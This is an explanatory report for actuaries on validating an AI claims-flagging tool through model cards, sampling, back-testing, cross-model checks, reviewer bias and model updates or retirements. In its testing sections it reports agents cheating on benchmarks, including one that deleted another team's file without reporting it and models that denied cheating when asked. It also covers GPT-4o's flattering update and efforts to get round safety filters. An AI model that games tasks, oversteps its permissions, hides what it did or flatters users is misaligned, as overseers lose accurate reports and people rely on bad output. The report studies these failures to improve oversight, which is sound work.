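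| Point in section 3.4 | What the card offers | Enough for the reserve? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original intended purpose | A general-purpose model, with particular work on writing, coding and health | No |
| General operation | ChatGPT switches between a fast model and a slower one that reasons first, while companies that connect directly choose a model; the training data get a brief general description | Partly |
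| Major sensitivities and dependencies | Tests of attempts to get round the safety rules, of hostile instructions hidden in web pages and tool results, and of conflicts between instructions | Hardly |
| Key strengths and limitations | Rates of factual error, deception and unsafe answers, mostly compared with older models | Partly |

The card's main figure on errors is of little use here. OpenAI reported that GPT-5's reasoning model had a 65% lower rate of factual errors than its predecessor, o3, on typical ChatGPT questions. Those are errors about the world, such as a wrong date, whereas the claims tool misreads the phrase "thinking about talking to a lawyer" in the correct note.

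In another, more useful test reported in the card, OpenAI's researchers asked questions about scientific charts after removing the charts. The older model o3 answered as if it could see them 87% of the time, and GPT-5's reasoning model did so 9% of the time. Claim files contain many scanned letters and photographs, and some fail to load. If attachments were missing from 300 of the 10,000 files, a 9% rate would mean about 27 flags based on documents the model never received. The true rate for claim files could be quite different, but the actuary now knows to ask the vendor how the product handles a missing attachment.

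OpenAI's card is worth an hour of the actuary's time, mainly as a source of ideas for tests. It can't provide a basic understanding of the claims tool, because it leaves out the vendor's instructions and cut-off, which OpenAI had no reason to know about. The actuary would need a second card from the vendor, and no law requires the vendor to write one for this product.

### What outside testers add

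Developers choose what to test and what to publish in their own cards, but outside testers can run the same tests on every company's models. On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work or by reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent assigned to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

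Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios, repeating each variant five times, and averaged the share of runs in which the agent cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates.

The developer's name alone is a poor guide to how often a model cheats, however. Rates for Google's models range from 8.0% of runs for Gemini 4 Neon, through 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, to nearly 63%. An actuary whose vendor will say only that the product "uses Gemini" can't tell which rate is relevant, so the tracker's results are a reason to insist on the exact model name.

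These rates don't carry over directly to the claims tool, because a model that reads one file and returns one label has little opportunity to cheat. An agent that works through 10,000 files by itself has more, since it could skim the first page of each and return a plausible flag. The tracker gives a vendor planning such an agent good reason to start with a model near the top of the list and still check for skipped pages.

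Outside testing also requires trust. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from judging whether the scenarios are fair. It sells evaluations to the companies it ranks, and Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers them findings rigorous enough to cite in a model card. Its co-founder Zico Kolter also sits on OpenAI's board, as PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools* mentions, and OpenAI's model ranked first. Nothing suggests that this affected the results, and the tracker's site has an independence policy. But readers of AI test results have no protection like the rule that bars an audit firm from signing a client's accounts if one of its partners sits on the client's board.

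Government testers have fewer commercial ties. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Most did not admit it when asked. So if the actuary doubts a flag, they shouldn't rely on the model's answer about whether it read the whole file. A log of the pages the vendor's software sent to the model would be better evidence.

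### Developers' reasons for saying less

Developers have good reasons to withhold some information. The most familiar is protecting trade secrets, which justifies keeping weights and training methods private, but an actuary doesn't need either. An actuary needs to know when the model changed, how often it gives a different answer on a second run, and how it handles hedged statements. A competitor would gain very little from those facts. European law gets this somewhat backwards, because Annex XII requires developers to share the number of parameters, which would help a rival but not an actuary, and leaves out error rates.

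The transparency scores also suggest that secrecy doesn't fully explain why developers disclose so little. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba let anyone download their main models and still average 30, so they can't be withholding information to protect the models themselves. They may well want to protect the details of their training data, particularly where copyright holders might sue. Developers may also fear that a weakness they publish will be used against them in a lawsuit, which is one reason for proposals to offer immunity in exchange for disclosure.

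Security is a better reason to withhold information in some cases. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, advise developers to share most documentation publicly but accept that they can leave out details such as vulnerabilities, especially if auditors can see them. On a smaller scale, a claimant's lawyer who learned which phrases trigger a flag in the claims tool could put them in every letter, hoping for an early phone call and a quick offer. That risk justifies keeping the phrases off the vendor's website, but not withholding them from an actuary who has signed a confidentiality agreement, and Standard 56 doesn't make actuaries publish confidential information.

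The hardest reason to answer is that developers don't know what people will use their models for. OpenAI could not have tested GPT-5 on adjusters' notes for every insurer, and a long list of untested uses would help nobody. But developers can test a model's general behavior without knowing how it will be used. The test with missing charts had nothing to do with insurance, yet it produced the most useful figure in the system card for setting reserves. Developers could also measure how often a model mistakes an intention for an act, or how its accuracy falls as a file gets longer.

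Barrett and colleagues recommend that each organisation take on the risk management work for which it has substantially better information or ability than others in the chain. By that principle, the developer should test how the model reads text in general, and the vendor should test how the product reads claim notes. The vendor cannot claim that it didn't know the use, because it designed the product for claim files and wrote the instructions. Running 1,000 settled claims through the tool would cost $500 to $5,000 at the prices of Lieberthal and colleagues' prototype, and someone would also have to look up which claims went to court. The actuary should ask for the resulting counts of false alarms and missed lawsuits before the firm signs the contract, when the vendor has more reason to provide them.

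## Checking results when the model cannot be inspected

If the vendor won't run settled claims through its tool, the actuary can still test the tool using the notes that went in and the flags that came out. Public test scores are a poor substitute, because even a good exam score is weak evidence of how well a model reads an adjuster's shorthand. *INS-ActBench* (Chen, Lin and Xu, 2026) tested nine language models on questions from the exams of 16 actuarial associations. The best models beat a group of five actuarially trained people on textbook knowledge, but they did much worse on long business cases and on spreadsheet and coding tasks.

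### How many files to read

Suppose the tool misreads a fraction p of the notes and somebody checks n notes picked at random. Each note has a chance of 1 − p of being right, so the chance that all n are right is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one error is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

The table applies this to the 10,000 claims, again at ten minutes a file. The dollar figures assume that all the errors change the reserve in the same direction.

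| Share of notes misread | Effect on the reserve | 30 files (5 hours) | 300 files (50 hours) | 3,000 files (500 hours) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | Up to $40 million | 96% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | Up to $4 million | 26% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | Up to $400,000 | 3% | 26% | 95% |

(The formula slightly understates the last column, because 3,000 files are a large part of 10,000.)

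If 300 random notes contain no errors, the actuary can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, since at a 1% rate only about one such sample in twenty would have no errors. The sample could still miss rarer errors, since errors that occur once in 1,000 notes would appear in only 26% of samples this size.

Errors that rare hardly matter for a reserve, because ten wrong flags change a $248 million reserve by at most $400,000. Clustered errors are more worrying. Suppose adjusters in one of the insurer's offices write "LOR recd" when a lawyer's letter of representation arrives, and the tool doesn't treat it as a sign of a lawsuit. If the tool misses 40 lawsuits that way, a random sample of 300 unflagged files has about a 75% chance of including at least one of them, but a single miss is easy to dismiss as an isolated mistake. A sample of the same size that includes files from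 every office is more likely to expose the pattern.

The actuary also needs separate samples of flagged and unflagged files. The first sample of 30 flagged files contained five errors, which meant the right correction could be anywhere from $3 million to $17 million. Finding 50 errors in 300 flagged files would narrow that range to roughly $6 million to $10 million. If 300 sampled unflagged files contain no missed lawsuits, the tool has probably missed no more than about 88 in total, worth $3.5 million.

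An "error" here only means that the reader disagreed with the tool, and readers also disagree with each other. Two reviewers graded Lieberthal and colleagues' prototype on a five-point scale. In 38 of 200 assessments, their scores were at least two points apart and a third person had to settle them. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.53. So two people should read some of the same files without seeing each other's answers. If they differ on 10% of the files, an estimated error rate of 2% for the tool doesn't mean much.

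The prototype also attached a confidence score to each answer. The reviewers agreed with more than 95% of the answers that scored above 0.85 and about 85% of those between 0.70 and 0.85. An actuary could use such scores to decide which files to read first. But a language model wrote most of the test documents, and Lieberthal and colleagues warn that real records are messier, so the scores may be less reliable on them.

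### Waiting for the claims to close

A reader can judge whether a flag follows from the note, but not whether the claim will end up in court. To check that, the actuary needs to back-test the tool by running it on old claims and comparing its flags with what happened. The Actuarial Standards Board's Standard 56 lists comparison with past results first among the ways to validate a model's output.

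A back-test is fair only if the tool is given just what the insurer knew at the time. A claim file from 2022 may now contain later court papers. Blier-Wong would therefore use only notes written by the date of the reserve being tested, and would never tune the system on one snapshot of a claim and test it on a later snapshot of the same claim. Even then, a 2026 model tested on 2022 claims may have learned about later court rulings or medical developments during training, an advantage it won't have on this year's claims.

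Back-testing this year's flags means waiting for the outcomes. After the $8 million correction, the reserve assumes that 1,000 of the 1,200 flagged claims, or ten in every twelve, will go to court. Suppose that a year later 12 flagged claims have closed and only eight of them went to court. If the same share held for all 1,200, the reserve would be another $8 million too high. But even if the ten-in-twelve assumption were right, eight or fewer of the 12 would go to court about one time in eight by chance. The count would have to be seven or fewer to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Evaluating models* notes that in back-tests with a handful of observations, only "egregiously bad" results can be statistically significant. It recommends repeating the test every quarter or year, so that evidence accumulates.

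Claims without a lawsuit tend to close sooner. If an actuary uses closed claims to check a tool that flags likely lawsuits, early results therefore tend to overstate its false alarms and understate the lawsuits it missed. The actuary can get results sooner by counting lawsuits as they are filed, but injured people often have years in which to sue.

Lieberthal and colleagues avoided waiting for real outcomes by using 420 synthetic claims whose final cost they knew. They ran a standard reserving method once on all the claims together and once on the claims sorted by the severity rating the model had extracted. Sorting cut the error in the estimate of unpaid costs from 6.5% to 4.0%. The improvement was about $20,000 on claims costing $28 million in total, and they didn't test whether it could be due to chance.

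### A second opinion from another model

Standard 56 also suggests comparing a model's output with that of an alternative model. This is quick and fairly cheap, but it's less clear how reassuring their agreement is.

Suppose the claims tool and the rival each misread 10% of notes. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of notes and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. They therefore agree on 82% of notes, and 1 ÷ 82, or about 1.2%, of the answers they agree on are wrong.

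Now suppose the rival also errs on 60% of the notes the tool gets wrong. Both are then wrong on 0.1 × 0.6 = 6% of notes. The tool alone is wrong on 4%, the rival alone is wrong on 4%, and both are right on the remaining 86%. They agree on 92% of notes, and 6.5% of those shared answers (6 ÷ 92) are wrong.

| Out of 10,000 notes | Independent errors | Rival repeats 60% of the tool's errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
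| Both right | 8,100 | 8,600 |
| Both wrong | 100 | 600 |
| The models disagree | 1,800 | 800 |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 1.2% | 6.5% |

Agreement rises from 82% to 92% as the check gets worse, so a vendor who reports that two models nearly always agree may be describing a weak check. The actuary can test for this by reading 300 files on which the models agree. The actuary should expect to find about four mistakes if the models' errors are independent, and about 20 if they are as correlated as in the second case.

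*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. Among 71 models answering four-option questions, the average was 60%, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models answering questions that mostly had ten options, it was 42%, against 13%. The 60% in the worked example is instead the chance that the rival errs at all on a note the tool misreads. Two models that both misread a note always agree, because a yes-or-no flag has only one wrong value.

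Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions, a task closer to judging claim notes. When errors were measured against human ratings, two models' errors typically had a correlation of about 0.65, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Some of that correlation may come from the human ratings, because an odd one makes every model look wrong in the same direction. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

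Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured whether two models tend to be wrong on the same questions, which is closer to the worked example. Among 15 models from nine companies, the average correlation between errors was 0.46 on a mixed set of mostly easy questions and 0.38 on a harder set. If two models each err on 10% of notes, these correlations would mean that the rival also errs on 44% to 51% of the notes the tool misreads, and that 5.0% to 5.7% of the answers they agree on are wrong. Choosing a rival from another company helped only a little. On the mixed set, the average correlation was 0.46 for models from different companies and 0.53 for models from the same company. These were exam questions, so the correlation for claim notes could be higher or lower.

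A flag is also a forecast, and different models' forecasts may be even more correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an event that nobody expected makes every forecast wrong. Even so, consulting all three models was only slightly more informative than consulting one.

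Comparing answers from several models doesn't help much either. Chen found that 67 models all failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often chose a wrong one, because models that were wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. In medicine, *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) found that panels of three models were not consistently safer than their best member. Sometimes all three gave the same wrong answer, often with high confidence.

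Agreement between models is better evidence that an answer is right in some fields than in others. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were never unanimously wrong on 530 maths problems, but they were unanimously wrong on six of 198 graduate-level science questions. On one of those six, all four gave energy per mole when the answer key gave it per gram. All four had followed the same convention. Two models reading claim notes could be misled in the same way, for example if both treat any mention of a lawyer as the start of a lawsuit.

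A rival model is still useful if the actuary reviews the files on which the two models disagree. If their errors are as correlated as in the right-hand column of the table, the models disagree on 800 files, and the tool is wrong on 400 of them. The actuary would therefore find an error in half the files reviewed, compared with one in ten for files picked at random, but would miss the 600 errors the models share.

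To find errors that language models share, the actuary needs a different kind of check. *Theoria* (2026) compared three ways of verifying written reasoning, one that examines each step and two that judge the whole answer. At least one method made a mistake on 15 problems, but all three failed on only two. For the claims tool, a word search or a claims lawyer is more likely to expose a shared misreading than a third language model. If the actuary does use another model, it has to run on a different foundation model, and Blier-Wong points out that products from different vendors may run on the same one.

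### The person who checks

All of these checks end with a person reading files, often with the tool's answer in view. Researchers have tested, mostly with doctors, how well professionals notice wrong AI advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, while the doctors with unaltered suggestions scored 84.9%. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment, with a plausible range of 8 to 20.

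That average includes the three cases with sound advice. If the whole gap came from the altered cases, scores on those fell by about 28 points, even though only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the training helped, only that trained doctors could still be misled.

Experience seems to protect people more than a short course does, though not fully. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The system gave ten correct suggestions to build trust and was then wrong in 12 of 40 cases, so the test was harsher than using most real tools would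 be. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation in breast imaging, more advanced trainees were also much less susceptible, but only 20 trainees took part.

Nobody seems to have run such a trial on claims staff. If an experienced claims reader were as susceptible to wrong advice as the experienced radiologists, a review of all 1,200 flagged files would catch about 91 of the 200 false alarms and leave $4.4 million of the $8 million error in the reserve. A reader who performed as well as the radiologists did without wrong advice would leave $1.4 million.

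A tool's explanations of its own output may not protect users from its errors. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) cites a randomized study of 457 clinicians in which biased AI advice cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points, and image-based explanations gave no significant protection. Quoting the sentence behind each flag, as the engineers' approach suggests, should work better, but the tool still chooses which sentence to quote.

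Other trials are more encouraging. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* reports that participants diagnosed 57.5% of complex kidney cases correctly with AI help and 37.2% without it, and that errors caused by the AI were rare. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, 6.5% of responses from the medical model AMIE contained clinically significant fabrications, but the cardiologists using it spotted most of them and made fewer errors overall than without it. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* summarises a review of 106 experiments, in medicine and elsewhere. People with AI did better than people alone in 85% of them, but on average they did slightly worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

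These results don't really conflict, because in Pakistan the researchers planted errors in half of the cases to see whether doctors would notice, while the kidney and heart trials used the models' natural output, which was mostly right. The kidney model working alone scored 77.1%, so the doctors who used it lost nearly 20 points by not following it. People who resist bad advice can also ignore good advice. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) found that, among non-experts judging art, those who best resisted misleading advice did worse when the advice was correct. Misleading advice also cut accuracy in a professional dermatology task from 51.0% to 43.9%.

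Doctors defer more to an AI's suggestion if they see it before forming their own view, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. This is a good reason to hide the claims tool's flags from whoever reads the files. The actuary can also copy the trial in Pakistan by adding 20 files with deliberately wrong flags to the review pile. A reader who catches 12 of them is finding about 60% of the errors, so if the same reader finds 30 genuine errors, the files read probably contain about 50.

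### Does checking cost as much as the tool saves?

There may be little point in using a model if a professional has to check everything it produces. Blier-Wong accepts that a model that is cheap to run can be expensive to use if people must review much of its output. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives some evidence of this from medicine, describing a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked on cases with or without a language model. Doctors with the model took 519 seconds per case and those without it took 565, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the two groups' diagnostic scores were almost the same.

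The objection is strongest where each answer matters by itself. A lawyer who cites ten cases has to look up all ten, and courts have punished lawyers who didn't. Checking a sample of 300 patients doesn't show whether the answer for the next patient is right. But a reserve is a total, so the actuary needs to know how large the errors are overall and can leave most of them uncorrected. Reading 300 flagged and 300 unflagged files takes 100 hours, about 6% of the time needed to read everything.

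Without the tool, the firm might read 600 of the 10,000 files at random and project the share that look likely to end in court. If that share is around 10%, the estimate would be uncertain by about 2.4 percentage points either way, or $9.6 million. With the tool, the firm could instead read 300 flagged and 300 unflagged files, and it would know the correction for false alarms to within about $2 million either way. If the unflagged sample contained no missed lawsuits, missed lawsuits would add at most about $3.5 million. If it contained three, the plausible total of missed lawsuits would run from about 20 to 250, or from under $1 million to $10 million, and the tool would have roughly halved the uncertainty. So the tool can be worth having after an honest check, and its value depends mainly on how few lawsuits it misses.

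*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites evidence that people defer more to automated advice when it's harder to verify. If a firm gives its staff no time to check a tool's output, they will therefore probably accept it, even if the firm's policy requires them to review it.

### What to test and write down

Blier-Wong, of the University of Toronto, proposes tests and records that suit the claims tool well. The actuary should first write down whether a flag means that somebody has filed a lawsuit or only threatened one. The firm should keep the dated notes, the model version and the validation results with the flags. A later actuary can then run the same notes through another model, keep the rest of the calculation the same, and see how much of a change in the reserve comes from reading the notes differently. The same comparison is useful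 when the vendor changes its model.

He also separates whether the model read the note correctly from whether its reading improves the reserve. A correct flag may add nothing if the adjuster has already raised the estimate for that claim because a lawyer is involved. To test for improvement, he would compare a reserving model that uses only the insurer's ordinary records, including the adjuster's estimate, with one that adds features learned from the insurer's own notes and one that uses a pretrained language model. An actuarial firm could run a smaller test by calculating an old reserve with and without the flags and comparing both with what the claims cost.

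The actuary can run two more of his tests without inspecting the model. One is to reword notes without changing the facts. The other is to run identical notes several times, which separates random variation from sensitivity to wording. Blier-Wong would measure the effect on the reserve in both tests, because differences that look small in the model's output may not be small in dollars.

The actuary can't settle some questions by checking more outputs. A good back-test can't show whether the model understood the notes or had already seen the outcomes in its training data. Claims that close after the developer's stated training cut-off are better evidence, but they can't show whether the model had seen the outcomes used in earlier tests. The flags may also partly depend on a claimant's first language or social background, which a note's wording may reveal. Failing to find such a link doesn't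 prove that there is none, and the actuary can't measure the effect directly if the insurer never recorded the characteristic.

An insurer also cannot tell from its own outputs what is happening at other insurers. Blier-Wong gives the example of a shared language model that mistakes threats of legal action for lawsuits already filed. Every insurer using the model would make the same mistake at the same time, so the error would look normal when an insurer compared its reserves with those of its competitors.

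A model can also be right for a reason that won't last. Suppose the tool flags notes that mention a certain town, where a law firm advertises heavily and many injured people sue. Those flags would pass a file review and a back-test, but if the firm closed and fewer people sued, the tool would still flag the town's claims. Changing the town's name in a few test notes would show that the tool relies on the name, but only if someone thought to try it.

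## When the model changes, degrades or is withdrawn

At the end of 2026 the insurer again has 10,000 open claims. They look much like last year's, and the injured people are just as likely to sue. But the vendor has updated the claims tool, which now flags 9% of the claims instead of 12%. With the same averages, and before any correction for false alarms, the reserve is:

900 × $60,000 + 9,100 × $20,000 = $54 million + $182 million = $236 million

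The new figure is $12 million less than last year's $248 million. The difference raises the insurer's pre-tax profit by the same amount, so management is unlikely to object. An actuary who doesn't know the model was updated may well conclude that fewer people are suing, and could give a plausible reason for it.

Customers don't always hear when developers and vendors change their systems. Anthropic and OpenAI have published fairly detailed accounts of four cases from 2025 and 2026, and customers found out much sooner in some than in others.

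### Three bugs in one month

On 5 August 2025 Anthropic's systems began sending some requests for its model Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which were meant for a coming version that accepts much longer inputs. The error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, according to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). On 29 August a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers made the error much more common. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* reports that it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. By then engineers had introduced two more bugs. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes made a model discard the most probable next word.

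A customer's exposure depended on how it reached the model. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong server. On Amazon's cloud service, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's it was below 0.0004%. An actuarial firm that ran its 10,000 files in the worst hour would have had about 1,600 misrouted if it used Anthropic's own service, 18 through Amazon and probably none through Google. But a customer whose first request went to the wrong server tended to stay there, so one firm could have had most of its files misrouted and another none.

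Users noticed the drop in Claude's quality before Anthropic did. By late August developers were sharing examples of poor answers on Reddit, X and YouTube, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Anthropic's own tests had missed the problem, in part because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also said, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), that its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

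Anthropic first gave customers dates and model names on 9 September, 35 days after the first bug began, in a status-page notice titled *Model output quality* (2025). The notice described two of the bugs and gave the share of misrouted requests as "a small percentage". Anthropic published the 16% figure in its full technical account on 17 September.

A misrouted file doesn't necessarily get a wrong flag. If one in ten of the 1,600 files got one, and every error was in the same direction, the reserve would move by $6.4 million. If the errors went both ways, most of that would cancel out. An actuary who had recorded when each file went through, and to which model, could have seen on 9 September that the run fell in the bad period and repeated the run. An actuary who bought through a vendor would first have had to find out which model and cloud service the vendor used.

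### A changed product around an unchanged model

In spring 2026 users complained for about six weeks that Claude Code had become worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the weights of the underlying models had not changed. Customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API) were unaffected.

Anthropic had changed the product instead, three times, as it explained in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*:

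- On 4 March it lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long pauses made the program look frozen. It restored the old default on 7 April.
- On 26 March it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. Because of a bug, the program kept clearing it at every turn, so Claude forgot why it was doing things. Engineers fixed this on 10 April.
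- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, and removed it four days later.

Anthropic did not say what share of users were affected overall. Each change reached a different group at a different time, so the complaints looked like random grumbling. A notice inside the program explained the lower reasoning setting when it took effect, but most users did not change it. Anthropic explained all three changes on 23 April, 50 days after the first, and reset users' usage limits.

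The instruction to keep answers short is the most worrying of the three for the actuary. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks and found no loss of quality. A 3% drop appeared on one test only when staff later ran a broader set, removing one line of the instructions at a time. Like the Claude Code team, the claims vendor writes instructions for the model, which it sends with every file, and it probably has fewer testers. If it added a line telling the model to be brief, perhaps to save money, the flags might change even though the foundation model had not.

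### An update that agreed with everyone

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this to several changes that had each looked good separately. One trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them.

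Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company launched it anyway because its formal tests looked fine and the small group of users who had tried the update liked it. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the hidden instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users had the old version back overnight and that paying users were due to follow on 29 April.

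OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It published a first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May.

The update made GPT-4o in ChatGPT a less reliable source of second opinions that weekend. If an actuary had pasted in a claim note and added "I think this one is going to court", the model would have been more likely than usual to praise that judgement. Errors of this kind are hard to spot because they match what the professional already believes.

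### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, it received an order from the US government barring foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using either. The company could not immediately check its users' nationality, so that evening it switched both models off for every customer but kept its other models running. It apologised the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The government was concerned that people might get round the safeguards that stop the model from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic thought the evidence was too thin to justify a recall, but it complied. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, by several accounts, this was the first export control aimed at particular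 AI models.

Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Mythos 5, which Anthropic had offered only to selected partners, came back in the last week of June for more than 100 American companies and agencies. Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown, but customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer.

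The redeployed service was slightly different. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a stricter safety filter that also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. When the filter stops a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it and the user gets a notice. Claim notes about back injuries should rarely trigger a filter aimed at hackers, but a vendor that ignored the notices could end up with flags from two models under one name.

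Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few companies could have built much on it. The same order against a two-year-old model would have stopped thousands of products. Companies have to know where they use a model before they can replace it, and many could not have found this out quickly. *Your Model Is a Dependency* (Soto Valero, 2026) cites a study of 26 of the world's most important banks, fewer than half of which had a central inventory of their AI systems.

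Ordinary outages are far more common. The internet measurement company Ookla counts a disruption day when users report more than ten times as many problems with a service as on its median day. Across ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, such days rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, including 39 for Claude, according to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026). Growth in use explains part of the rise, since Claude's median is low because hardly anyone reported problems with it in early 2025. A day's outage matters more to a doctor with a patient in the room than to an actuary who has weeks to set a reserve.

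### Pinning a version

The usual protection against unannounced changes is version pinning. The vendor's software requests a specific dated version of a model rather than a name ending in "latest", which the developer redirects to each new version. In 2025 Anthropic recommended dated names for products in daily use and told customers that these versions were identical on every platform and did not change.

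Pinning a model version would have helped with only one of the four failures. The OpenAI update that made the model flatter users applied to ChatGPT, so a vendor that called a dated version directly should not have received it. Customers who had pinned Sonnet 4 still had requests sent to the wrong servers in August 2025. Claude Code's users stayed on the same model versions throughout, so pinning would not have helped them. Fable 5 became unavailable on 12 June 2026, even to customers who had pinned it.

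Anthropic now describes the promise more carefully, saying that the weights behind a name stay fixed but that the company can change the software that routes requests, filters them for safety and picks each word. These changes occasionally alter the answers slightly, so, as Soto Valero points out, pinning a model's name does not pin the computation behind it. A vendor should still pin the name, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a change in the flags comes from a new model or from something else.

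### Retirement dates

Developers also withdraw old versions on a schedule, to free computing capacity for new ones. Claude Opus 4.1 had the date 5 August 2025 in its name, and Anthropic retired it exactly a year later. Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14 months, and many injury claims stay open longer than that.

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets out the company's commitment to give at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model, after which requests to that model fail. Anthropic gave notice for Opus 4.5 on 23 November 2026 and plans to retire it on 22 January 2027, around the time many actuaries finish their year-end reserves. It emails customers who use the model directly through its API, and none of those emails would reach the actuary. Customers on cloud platforms have to look up the dates themselves, and Amazon and Google set their own dates for their platforms.

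OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models, three months for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or legal compliance requires it to move faster. In October 2026, though, it gave three months' notice that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o would shut down in January 2027. A customer complained on OpenAI's forum that this was less than the required notice.

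If the claims tool ran on GPT-5 for last year's reserve, the vendor has had to replace the model. OpenAI gave notice on 11 June 2026 and will shut GPT-5 down on 11 December. This would be enough to explain the update in the invented case, and the vendor had six months to mention it.

When a model is retired on Microsoft's cloud, the effect on the actuary's tool depends on a setting that the tool's vendor chose and the actuary has probably never heard of. Under one option, the tool stops working when the old model is retired. Under the others, Microsoft automatically moves it to a newer version. Most software engineers would prefer the automatic upgrade, since customers hate outages. The actuary is better off with the outage, because they will call the vendor if the tool returns an error but will sign off on 900 flags without realizing that a different model produced them.

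Saved output is the only dependable record of what a retired model did. Anthropic keeps the weights of old models but does not let customers run them, though it hopes to one day. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity to keep using an old model, but this is unlikely to suit a small practice. Even while a model is available, its output is difficult to reproduce exactly. Customers could once turn down a setting called temperature to make a model's answers less random, but Anthropic's newer models no longer accept this setting.

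### What it costs to replace a model

In October 2026 the technology site VentureBeat surveyed people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. It asked whether the company had replaced the model inside a working AI system in the past year while keeping the rest of the application. Of the respondents, 47% said yes. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reports what happened at those companies:

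| Result of the swap | Share of companies that swapped |
| --- | --- |
| It took almost no effort | 13% |
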